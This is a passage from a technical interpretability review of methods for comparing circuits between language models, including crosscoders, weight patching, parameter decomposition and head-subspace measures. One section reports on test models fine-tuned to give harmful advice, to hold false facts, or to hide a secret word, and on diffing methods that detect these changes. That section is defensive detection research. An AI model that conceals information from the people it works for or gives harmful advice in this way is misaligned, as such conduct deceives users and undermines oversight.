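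The type of transcoder also affects what a graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of all later ones. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven similar features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. If one model built up a signal gradually and another computed it in one step, their cross-layer graphs could therefore look alike.

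### One dictionary for two models

Training a separate dictionary on each model produces two lists of features with no agreed correspondence. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both models' activations on the same text. Each feature j has a single activation fⱼ, which the models share, and two directions, aⱼ for the first model and bⱼ for the second. The crosscoder rebuilds the first model's activation from the fⱼaⱼ terms and the second model's from the fⱼbⱼ terms. The original version minimises

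loss = ‖error in first model‖² + ‖error in second model‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖),

where ‖aⱼ‖ is the length, or norm, of aⱼ, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The two lengths indicate how much each model uses the feature:

relative norm = ½ [1 + (‖bⱼ‖ − ‖aⱼ‖) / (the larger of ‖aⱼ‖ and ‖bⱼ‖)].

A value of 0 means only the first model uses the feature, 1 means only the second does, and 0.5 means both use it equally. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) counts features with values between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those below 0.1 or above 0.9 as exclusive to one model.

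In the invented name-copying models, a repeated name lowers a logit by 2 in the reference model and by 1.5 in the model with a weighting difference. The effect might be smaller because the feature for repetition is weaker or because later layers give it less weight.

| Second model | Length of the feature's direction | Weight in later layers | Effect on the logit | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
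| Same as the reference | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Weaker feature | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| Less weight in later layers | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The crosscoder can't distinguish the last model from the reference, because it compares activations at one layer and the difference arises after that layer. Two models can share every feature at that layer and still behave differently, so the researcher also needs to know how strong the links leaving each feature are. One way to measure the combined strength of a feature's links is to remove the feature from each model and record how far the logit moves.

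A context-dependent difference can look like a new feature. Suppose the second model fails to detect repetition across a long aside. A single activation fⱼ can't be right for both models on those prompts, so the crosscoder may learn one shared feature for short prompts and another, exclusive to the first model, for prompts with an aside. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or changed which inputs activate an existing one.

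### Features that only look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 wherever it occurs, and its true length is 0.8 in a base model and 2.0 in the chat model fine-tuned from it. With λ = 1.6, the crosscoder could represent it in either of these ways:

| Lengths in the dictionary | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
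| 0.8 and 2.0 (the true lengths) | 0 | 4.48 | 4.48 |
| 0 and 1.2 | 1.28 | 1.92 | 3.20 |

The second option has the lowest possible loss. It raises the relative norm from 0.8 to 1, so the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

They call a second artefact latent decoupling. If a feature has a length of 1 in both models, a single shared feature incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1), and a pair of exclusive features, one for each model, incurs λ × 1 twice. The totals are equal, so the loss does not favour the shared version.

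Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling to detect both artefacts. They take a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model and find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. In the shrinkage example, the dictionary's direction has a length of 1.2, so the best multiples are 0.8 / 1.2 = 0.67 for the base model and 2.0 / 1.2 = 1.67 for the chat model. The ratio of the base multiple to the chat multiple is 0.4, the same as the true ratio of the lengths. A truly exclusive feature would have a ratio near 0.

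They also changed the sparsity rule to BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of inputs instead of penalizing length. A shared feature takes up one of these places, while a pair of exclusive features takes up two, so training favors shared features.

Minder and colleagues compared the two rules on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the Latent Scaling checks. Most of the features that the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled as chat-only passed.

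The researchers then tested whether the features explain the difference in behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own. They took 3,176 features from each crosscoder and compared the half with the highest relative norms to the other half. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response and the bottom half closed 6%. For the original crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half.

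A simpler intervention, which uses no dictionary, copies the chat model's whole activation at the special markers that separate the user's messages from the replies. It matched or slightly beat the intervention that used the most chat-specific half of the features. Much of what distinguishes the chat model therefore passes through a few positions.

### Narrow changes and different designs

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic often changes activations only slightly, so training penalizes a crosscoder very little for failing to represent the change. If an activation has a length of 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, leaving out the change adds only 0.25 to the squared error, compared with 100 for leaving out the whole activation.

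Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that makes the change itself a target:

delta loss = ‖(second model's activation − first model's activation) − Σ fⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ)‖².

The sum leaves out the fifth of the dictionary reserved for what the models share. Training also used prompts followed by responses from each model, because the fine-tuned model's responses make the changes more apparent.

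The researchers tested the method on ten models of up to 9 billion parameters. Six had learned to give harmful advice, two had learned false facts, one had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints, and one had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. They counted a method as successful if it found a feature that was active on relevant text and changed the model's behaviour when they added or subtracted the feature's direction.

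Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder that also reserves features for what the models share, but has no delta loss, succeeded on six. The researchers count four successes for each of two BatchTopK crosscoders, although their text lists five for one of them. None of these alternatives found the change in the three Llama models that had learned to give harmful advice.

The advantage over a method without a dictionary is less clear. In the Activation Difference Lens, a language model analyzes the average change in activations and sends the fine-tuned model prompts about it. A separate language model scored how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the fine-tuning. The two methods scored about the same, except on the preference for cats, where the Activation Difference Lens did better. The comparison is approximate because the scores for the Activation Difference Lens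 are the best ones reported in an earlier paper.

Adding the harmful-advice direction to the original models also made them give harmful advice. So their later layers could already respond to it, and fine-tuning may have strengthened or activated an existing signal. But steering alone can't establish this, because the result could be another subspace illusion. Also, subtracting the direction from the fine-tuned models reduced harmful advice less than adding it to the original models increased it.

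Kassem and colleagues ran a control comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They define a feature's relative norm as its length in one model divided by the sum of its lengths in both. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so its two lengths differed by at most about 3%. A feature 10% shorter in one model would have a relative norm of 0.474, well outside that range, though features may vary more when the models differ.

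Models of different designs have no matching components, but a crosscoder can still compare them if their text is aligned. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary before training into features for the first model, features for the second, and shared features. The crosscoder must rebuild each model's activations from that model's own features and the shared ones. In simulated data with 2,048 known properties, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this dedicated-feature crosscoder found more of the exclusive properties than a standard crosscoder, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive.

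Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a feature in Llama for claims of American superiority and several in Qwen for Chinese government narratives. A standard crosscoder found only one broad version of the Qwen features. Their method sets the number of exclusive features in advance and gives each one zero length in the other model by design, so the zero length isn't evidence that the other model lacks the feature.

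They therefore ran a separate check that does not depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translated each feature's direction, and steered both models with it. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. The dedicated features were more likely than the standard crosscoder's to have completely different effects in the two models. This supports the claim that the dedicated features are exclusive to one model, although the linear map may translate some directions badly.

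### Training the dictionary again

A feature can also be missing from one model's dictionary because the dictionary's training run happened not to learn it. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random start.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run learned a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

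The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments. Removing a large number of them hurt the model's predictions less than removing far fewer stable ones. Instability is therefore less of a concern for studying a model's main behaviour than for studying a subtle difference between two models, which may itself be a small effect. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features occupy much the same subspace in every run, but that each run divides it differently. Comparing subspaces is therefore safer than matching these features one by one.

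Feature circuits vary, as circuits of components do, partly because of the cutoff in a TopK dictionary. Suppose the dictionary keeps the 16 highest-scoring features, and the scores in 16th and 17th place are 1.01 and 1.00. If fine-tuning lowers the first of these scores by 0.02, the two features swap places. One activation drops from 1.01 to 0 and the other rises from 0 to 1.00, so a tiny difference in weighting looks like a different set of features.

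*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) reports that, in five pairs of public TopK dictionaries for small Pythia models, removing one feature changed which features the next layer's dictionary selected in 74–89% of cases. When the selection changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations. The equivalent figure was only 5% in a pair of dictionaries that keep every positive score, so the jumps in activations come mainly from the TopK selection rule.

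Li also trained the same pair of dictionaries on Pythia-70M several times and rewrote the graph from one run in terms of another run's features. This recovered 85% of the graph, measured by squared link strength, using all of the second run's features, but only 47% using just the features that the second run had selected. Most of the loss came from features just below the cutoff. A 47% match between two models' graphs would therefore be little evidence of a difference.

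Graphs for different prompts may overlap more in their most important features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features that contribute to a model's internal representation of concepts such as toxicity and sentiment. It finds that peripheral features vary from graph to graph, but the most predictive features appear 6 to 21 times as often as random ones.

### What the dictionary leaves out

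Each activation is the sum of what the dictionary rebuilds and a remainder, so the difference between two models also has two parts:

difference in activations = difference in reconstructions + difference in remainders.

A comparison of features covers only the first part. The second can be large, as these measurements of what dictionaries leave out show:

| Source | Model | Dictionary | Share left out |
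|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | SAEs | 7.1% and 6.3% |
| Li | Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | SAEs | 12.5% and 14.8% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | Cross-layer transcoder | 11.5% |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Cross-layer transcoder | 21.7% |

The shares are squared errors as a fraction of the total. If fine-tuning moves an activation by a fifth of its length, the squared size of the move is 4% of the total. The layer 3 dictionary for Pythia-70M leaves out about three times as much, so it could miss the whole move.

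Minder and colleagues measured how much of the chat model's behaviour is in the remainder that the crosscoder leaves unexplained. Over full responses, adding all of the crosscoder's features to the base model's activations closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions. Combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's remainder closed slightly more, so the remainder mattered at least as much as the features. Near the start of a response, however, the features closed 78% of the gap and the remainder closed much less.

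The readable circuits that Marks and colleagues found also depend on remainders. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the remainders in the residual stream. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that the interpretable part of these circuits relies on a part that nobody has interpreted.

Ignoring changes in the remainder can exaggerate a difference as well as hide one. Li removed features at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and predicted the effect on subject–verb agreement from the features at layer 4, leaving the remainder unchanged. A method that allowed features to switch on and off predicted their activations much more accurately than one that didn't, but it predicted the change in logit difference less accurately, with an average error of 0.285 compared with 0.146. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237. In the real model, the remainder changes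 too and cancels part of what the switching features appear to do. Two models could therefore have noticeably different active features but nearly the same full activations.

### Circuits of neurons

Using the model's own neurons avoids both the remainder and the variation between training runs, but early results suggested the circuits would be far too large. Marks and colleagues needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to explain half of the performance on subject–verb agreement.

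In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that much of the problem came from which values researchers had treated as neurons. Earlier work had used the entries of an MLP layer's output. Each entry mixes many neurons, so a property has no particular reason to line up with one entry. Arora and colleagues used the neurons in the middle of the layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. This made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller.

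They also replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, the attribution method that gave Li and Subramani such different circuits. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and the circuits were as small as those made of SAE features. The links were less compact, with about 100,000 needed among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons to exceed a faithfulness of 0.8.

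The neurons can be interpretable too. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the instruction-tuned Llama relied on 257 high-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues sorted 23 with clear descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Anthropic researchers had found the same groups with transcoder features in a different model. Changing the strength of a group changed the answer in five of the six cases. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

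Some dictionary features may just duplicate individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts and looked for stable features, meaning those that both learned. In most settings, more than half of the stable features matched individual neurons. A dictionary of a million features contained only 22,000 stable ones, close to the 20,480 neurons in the original model (counting positive and negative activations separately).

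Neurons are therefore a sensible first choice for comparing two versions of one model. They need no extra training, and every neuron in the original has a counterpart in the fine-tuned version. Arora and colleagues argue that new dictionary methods should have to outperform neurons. Dictionaries remain more useful for separately trained models, whose neurons don't correspond, and for properties spread over many neurons.

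Neuron circuits are also limited because they describe MLP layers but not the attention heads that move information between positions. The strongest results come from sentences with a fixed structure, and Li and Subramani found that the important neurons often change from prompt to prompt. Fine-tuning can also change a neuron's role without changing its place in the model. As with heads, a change in a neuron's activation doesn't show whether its own weights or its input changed.

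## What does comparing the weights themselves reveal?

Comparing weights can show where training changed a model, which may be several layers before the difference is easiest to see in its activations. The most direct method is to copy one component's weights from a fine-tuned model into the original and measure the effect. Researchers have also split weight matrices into simpler parts and compared the directions that attention heads read and write. These two approaches reveal structure inside and across heads, but the work that introduced them studied one model at a time.

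### Where a difference arises and where it shows

Suppose an early neuron detects an instruction to write in capital letters, and a later attention head copies the neuron's signal to the end of the prompt and doubles it. Fine-tuning raises the neuron's output from 0.5 to 1.5 but doesn't change the head's weights, so the signal at the end of the prompt rises from 1 to 3. A researcher copies one thing at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original.

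| Copied into the original model | Signal at the end of the prompt | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's activation | 3 | 1 |
| The head's activation | 3 | 1 |
| The neuron's weights | 3 | 1 |
| The head's weights | 1 | 0 |

Cross-model activation patching gives the neuron and the head the same score, although training changed only the neuron. Copying weights tells them apart.

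The contrast is greater when training spreads a change over many neurons. If ten neurons each account for a tenth of the rise, each scores 0.1 with either method. The head combines all ten signals, so it scores 1 when the researcher copies its activation and 0 when the researcher copies its weights. Activation patching would therefore rank the head first, even though it is the only part that training didn't change.

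### How weight patching works

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method to find where instruction tuning changes a model. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. Their six tasks came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing without commas or entirely in capitals.

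The smallest of these models has 229,376 neurons, so generating and grading full responses after every patch would take far too long. The next word alone is weak evidence of whether a model will keep following an instruction. Sun and colleagues therefore measured progress along a direction inside the model.

1. Run the instruction-tuned model on more than 400 pairs of prompts, with and without the instruction. Average the difference in the residual stream at a chosen position to get one direction for each layer.
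2. Add each layer's direction to the base model's activations. Keep the layer where this does most to make the base model follow the instruction (layer 17 of 28 in the smallest model).
3. Run both models on the same prompt, with the instruction, and measure how closely each one's residual stream aligns with the direction at that layer.
4. Copy the weights of one head or neuron from the instruction-tuned model into the base model, run the same prompt again, and measure the new alignment.

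The score is the average over prompts of

(patched alignment − base alignment) / (instruction-tuned alignment − base alignment).

If the alignment is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the instruction-tuned model and 0.3 after the patch, the score is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25.

A neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights, which determine how strongly it responds, and one set of outgoing weights, which determines what it adds to the layer's output. Sun and colleagues copied all three sets together. This matters because a change in one set can cancel a change in another. For example, doubling one incoming set and halving the outgoing set leaves the neuron's contribution the same, but copying only the outgoing weights into the original model would halve it.

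Testing every neuron this way took about 25 hours for the smallest model and 20 days for the largest, on three graphics cards. Sun and colleagues therefore screened neurons with an estimate similar to edge attribution patching:

estimated score = sum over the part's weights of (change in weight × gradient of the alignment) / gap in alignment.

The estimate took 6 seconds for the smallest model and 28 for the largest. It found about two thirds of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest in each model. The top 1,000 neurons from the two methods overlapped by 80% in the smallest model, 53% in the middle one and 49% in the largest. These overlaps are far above chance, but the estimate still misses many neurons. Like edge attribution patching, it can miss parts whose gradient is close to zero, such as a neuron that is almost inactive in the base model.

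### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

On the capital-letters task, activation patching ranked heads in the middle layers highest, along with some nearby neurons. Weight patching ranked neurons in the early layers highest, and the two lists had little in common. The example with ten neurons would produce this pattern.

Sun and colleagues then tested these parts in groups. Turning off a few of the top heads from activation patching sharply reduced performance, but copying those heads' weights into the base model restored little of it. Turning off the early neurons from weight patching also reduced performance sharply, and copying their weights restored much of it. They conclude that early neurons form a representation of the instruction, middle-layer heads gather and route it, and later neurons turn it into text.

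In a further test, Sun and colleagues took each of the top 20 heads from activation patching and looked for the 200 earlier neurons whose changed weights gave that head the most useful input. On average, 34–37% of these were also among the neurons from weight patching. The two rankings are less independent than they look, because both multiply the same changes in weights by gradients of the same alignment. The search from a head uses only the part of the gradient that passes through that head, so some overlap is built into the calculation. Sun and colleagues also ran exact patching of neurons in only a limited set of cases, so most of their findings about neurons depend on the estimate.

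The evidence from actual responses is stronger. Copying the weights of the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base models restored a substantial part of their instruction-following performance, and sets chosen by weight patching consistently did better than sets chosen by activation patching. This test favours weight patching because both copy weights, but it also directly tests where training stored the change. The sets are still fairly large, since 5% of the neurons in the smallest model is about 11,500.

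Sun and colleagues ranked neurons using only part of each neuron's weights. Either set of incoming weights alone recovered much of the full ranking, while the outgoing weights alone worked much less well. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have changed when and how strongly these neurons respond more than it changed the signal they send. The same test could help researchers distinguish a neuron that responds in new contexts from one that sends a new signal.

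Sun and colleagues also used their scores to merge models with different skills, giving each model more influence over the parts where it scored highest. Their method had the best average across six benchmarks in three of four model combinations. Merging a coding model and an instruction-following model this way scored 54.0 on IFEval, compared with 40.3 for simple averaging. The scores are evidently useful for merging, but this isn't clear evidence of where the skills are located, because the instruction-following model scored 35.5 on its own, so merging must have done more than preserve its existing ability.

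### What a weight patch can miss

The effect of a part's new weights depends on the rest of the model. In the earlier example, suppose fine-tuning also changes the head, so that it triples the neuron's signal instead of doubling it. The final signal is then 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the original model and 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 in the fine-tuned one, a gap of 3.5.

| Part | New weights in the original model | Original weights in the fine-tuned model |
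|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 → 3 (57% of the gap) | 4.5 → 1.5 (86% of the gap) |
| Head | 1 → 1.5 (14% of the gap) | 4.5 → 3 (43% of the gap) |

The head's new weights do little in the original model because they have little signal to multiply. The shares add up to 71% in one direction and 129% in the other. If the original neuron had produced no signal, copying the head's new weights there would have had no effect, even though the fine-tuned model depends on them.

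Something like this may happen in the Llama models, where no single early neuron accounted for the capital-letters behaviour, but turning off a fairly small group of these neurons made performance collapse abruptly. Researchers should therefore copy weights in both directions and test groups of parts as well as single ones.

The scores for heads have a problem of their own. In many current models, several heads share the same key and value weights. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, each set serves three heads, so copying it would change all three. Sun and colleagues avoid this by copying only a head's query and output weights, which creates two possible errors:

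- If fine-tuning changes what a head copies by changing its value weights, the patch leaves out that change.
- The attention score multiplies a query by a key, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights changes nothing. But copying the query weights alone would double the score, which would make two equivalent heads look different.

The patch copies all of a neuron's weights but only some of a head's, which also weakens the conclusion that neurons matter more than heads as the source of the change. Instruction tuning did change MLP weights more than attention weights on average, which fits that conclusion, but the size of a weight change doesn't determine how much it affects behaviour.

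The 2023 Llama-7B model doesn't share keys and values between heads, so a researcher could copy all four of a head's weight matrices between versions of the model. Doing this for the 40 value fetcher heads in FLoat, the version fine-tuned on arithmetic without LoRA, would show how much of its improvement in tracking boxes comes from changes in those heads. Prakash and colleagues' activation patching could not separate such changes from improvements in the heads' inputs.

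Measuring alignment with one direction could also miss a patch that changes the model's behaviour without moving the activation along that direction. Only six IFEval tasks produced directions strong enough for reliable analysis, so the results may not extend to the other tasks. Changes after the chosen layer can't affect the alignment, so Sun and colleagues used next-token predictions to study later parts of the model.

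Dividing by the gap is especially a problem when two models are nearly alike. If a patch changes the alignment by 0.01, a gap of 0.4 gives a score of 0.025, while a gap of 0.02 gives a score of 0.5. The method divides separately for each prompt, so a few prompts with tiny gaps could dominate the average. For subtle differences, it would be safer to report the raw changes or to divide the average change by the average gap.

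Weight patching also requires two models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same ancestor, because separately trained models may not represent information along the same directions.

### Splitting weight matrices into simpler parts

Weight patching still treats a head as one part. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead learn how to divide the weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

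W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + remainder.

Each part reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u, so it contributes (v · x)u for an input x. A matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, which lets the method separate properties that share dimensions through superposition.

The difficulty is that a matrix has many such sums. For example,

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ.

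Both sides split the same matrix into different parts. To choose between the two splits, Bushnaq and colleagues look for parts that the model often doesn't need. They train a second network to predict how important each part is at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training pushes most of these values towards 0, but the model's output must stay nearly the same when the unimportant parts shrink by any amount and in any combination. Training tests this with some random combinations and others that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

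Testing different combinations of parts matters when the parts cancel each other out. If one part adds 2 to a signal and another subtracts 2, removing both leaves the output unchanged, so a method that only tested them together could discard both. Removing either one alone changes the output, which shows that the model uses both. Testing combinations could also help separate opposing signals inside a head, which whole-head patching can't do.

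Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 parts in use across 24 weight matrices, of which an average of 205 were needed at each token. In a separate test, they varied the number of available parts from half to four times the original. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used more features whenever their dictionaries grew. A researcher comparing two models with this method would therefore have less reason to worry that the size of the decomposition had determined the result.

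The learned parts reconstruct the original model imperfectly. The original model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, was 2.71. Using all the learned parts without the remainder gave a loss of 2.72. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised it to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The reconstructed model also broke down when the optimiser had 160 steps instead of 20 to find a damaging combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete resistance to such combinations necessary. Even so, errors of this size could hide a subtle difference between two models.

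### Computation spread across several heads

All the heads in a layer take their queries from one large matrix, so a part of that matrix can span several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found that most query and key parts in the second layer of their model had some weight in every head. They treat this as weak evidence of shared computation, since a part could have weight in a head without doing anything important there.

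Attention to the previous token provides better evidence. One head in this layer puts most of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher comparing whole heads would probably call it the previous-token head. But several other heads also attend to that token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced much of this pattern to one query part and one key part, which interact strongly when two tokens are close together. The interaction appears in the main previous-token head and in others. Both parts are important at more than 96% of tokens.

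To find interactions like this, they split the attention score into pairs of parts:

score in head h = sum over pairs of (reading of query part × strength of the pair in head h × reading of key part).

The strength also depends on the distance between the two tokens. ACC++, the method for tracing why a head attends where it does, also splits attention scores by direction. It finds the directions separately for each head, whereas here the heads in a layer share them.

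The same layer contains parts with different roles. One query part responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and one key part responds to the word "it", so together they detect phrases such as "it is". Because most of these parts have weight in every head, a single head probably contributes both to this behaviour and to attending to recent tokens. A label such as "previous-token head" would therefore describe only some of what the head does.

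Spreading a computation over heads can also make two circuits look different when they aren't. Suppose two heads each supply half of a signal in one model, but 80% and 20% of it in another. Comparing the models head by head would show two changes, although the total signal is the same. If a single part of the weight matrix spans both heads, comparing the models part by part could show that only the division between heads has changed.

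Bushnaq and colleagues analyse one language model and do not compare it with another. The closest they come to a comparison is editing the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. This edit shows that a researcher can use the parts to change a model deliberately, but how well the method would work for comparing two models is still unknown.

If a researcher decomposed each model's weights separately, they would have to match the parts afterwards, as with two separately trained sparse dictionaries. For a model and its fine-tuned version, it might be better to decompose the difference between their weight matrices. LoRA adds a matrix that is already a sum of a few simple parts, but this matrix, too, can be split into such parts in many ways, so the individual parts need not correspond to separate changes in behaviour.

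### Comparing the directions that heads read and write

A simpler approach is to ask whether two heads are able to communicate. Each head reads from the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices and writes to it through its output matrix. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices covers only 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much two of these subspaces overlap:

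projection kernel = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄.

The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. The kernel is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the subspaces share ten dimensions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. For two random subspaces of this size, the kernel would average 64² / 768, or about 5.3.

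The kernel ignores how strongly a head uses each direction. An older measure from Elhage and colleagues, the Composition Score, gives more weight to strong directions. For example, suppose head A writes with a strength of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and head B reads two directions equally. The kernel treats A's two directions the same, while the Composition Score gives more weight to the first.

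| Directions that head B reads | Projection kernel | Simplified Composition Score |
|---|---|---|
| First and third | 1 | 0.70 |
| Second and third | 1 | 0.07 |

The heads share one direction in both cases, so the kernel is 1. But in the first case head B reads nearly everything that head A writes strongly, and in the second it reads very little of it. The kernel can therefore show that two heads share a channel, but not a difference in how strongly they use it.

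Ignoring strength seems to help find known circuits. Yamagiwa and colleagues scored 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked whether the top pairs contained heads with known roles, mainly from research on the name-copying task. They summarised the results as the area under a precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The kernel averaged 0.395 and the Composition Score 0.265. Since 36 of the 144 heads had a known role, a random ranking would score about 0.25, so the kernel's advantage is modest. For connections from one head's output to another's values, three other measures did better than the kernel.

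The kernel also missed some known connections. Earlier research had found that the circuit uses connections from the heads that detect a repeated name to the heads that signal name order, but the kernel gave these low scores. It did give high scores to pairs linking a head that signals name order to heads that copy the name. The kernel doesn't cover MLP layers, and because it doesn't depend on the prompt, it can't show that a connection matters in only some contexts.

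The kernel's link to causal effects is indirect. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the kernel with roles that other researchers had established partly by patching, but did not patch the connections themselves. A high score means that one head can write where another reads, not that a useful signal passes between them or that removing the signal would change the output. For example, layer 4, head 7 of GPT-2 small has high scores with many other heads and mostly attends to its own position. That would let it pass information to later layers, but the residual stream already does this without the head.

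Yamagiwa and colleagues also applied the kernel to two other small models, but always to pairs of heads within one model. It could also be used to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, where the kernel between a head's old and new output weights would show whether the head still writes to the same subspace. That comparison would be meaningless for separately trained models. But rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the kernel between two heads of the same model, so a researcher could calculate a table of scores within each model and compare the tables. Matching tables would suggest similar wiring, and patching the strongest connections in both models would then show whether they carry similar signals.

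## How can similar circuits be told apart from different ones in practice?

Telling similar circuits from different ones takes several tests, because almost every result has more than one explanation. Two lists of edges can differ because the search is unstable, and a swap between models can fail because the models carry the same signal along different directions. The table lists six steps and what a researcher can conclude from a positive result at each.

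| Step | Positive result | What the researcher can say |
|---|---|---|
| State the claim | It names the kind of difference, the prompts and the smallest effect that matters | Nothing yet, but some results would now count against the claim |
| Repeat the extraction in each model | Circuits differ more between the models than within them | The search selects different parts in the two models |
| Try the method on a known difference of similar size | The method finds it | If the method finds nothing in the real pair, a difference of that size is less likely |
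| Swap parts between the models in both directions | Behaviour shifts towards the donor's | These parts carry some of the difference |
| Predict behaviour in new contexts | One hypothesis predicts the results and its rival doesn't | The first hypothesis is better than that rival |
| Move to a finer level | Signals inside matching parts differ | The models differ in a way that the coarser method could not detect |

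### Stating the claim

"The two models use different circuits" is too vague to test. A testable version might be that fine-tuning increased the output of five named heads, and that this increase raised the rate at which the model agrees with false claims by at least 1 percentage point. Finding a new head in the circuit would not confirm this claim, because the claim is about how strongly existing heads contribute.

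A claim that two circuits are similar or different also needs to specify a level of description, as research on modular addition shows. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with 12 numbers, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add this way with 59 numbers and found two algorithms. Both place the numbers around a circle, but the Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs, while the Pizza algorithm averages the two points and finds which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

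If a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and p is how many numbers there are, the logits from the simplest such circle are

Clock: cos(2π(a + b − c) / p)

Pizza: |cos(π(a − b) / p)| × cos(2π(a + b − c) / p).

Both are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza logit also depends on how far apart the inputs are. With 12 numbers, these sums all have the answer 8:

| Sum | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 |
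|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 6 + 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 + 1 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 7 and 1 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which doesn't lie in any one slice. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

Zhong and colleagues describe these as qualitatively different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are two versions of one algorithm. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons responds to a set of roughly suitable answers, and the network outputs the answer where the sets overlap. This resembles finding a number below 91 from its remainders. If dividing by 7 leaves 3 and dividing by 13 leaves 10, the number must be 10.

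The two papers are compatible, because the networks combine their inputs differently but narrow down the answer in the same way. Anyone who claims that two models share an algorithm should therefore list the shared steps. A summary such as "It prefers the name that isn't repeated" is too coarse, because on ordinary prompts it describes all four invented name-copying models, including the one with a different mechanism.

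### Measuring noise within each model

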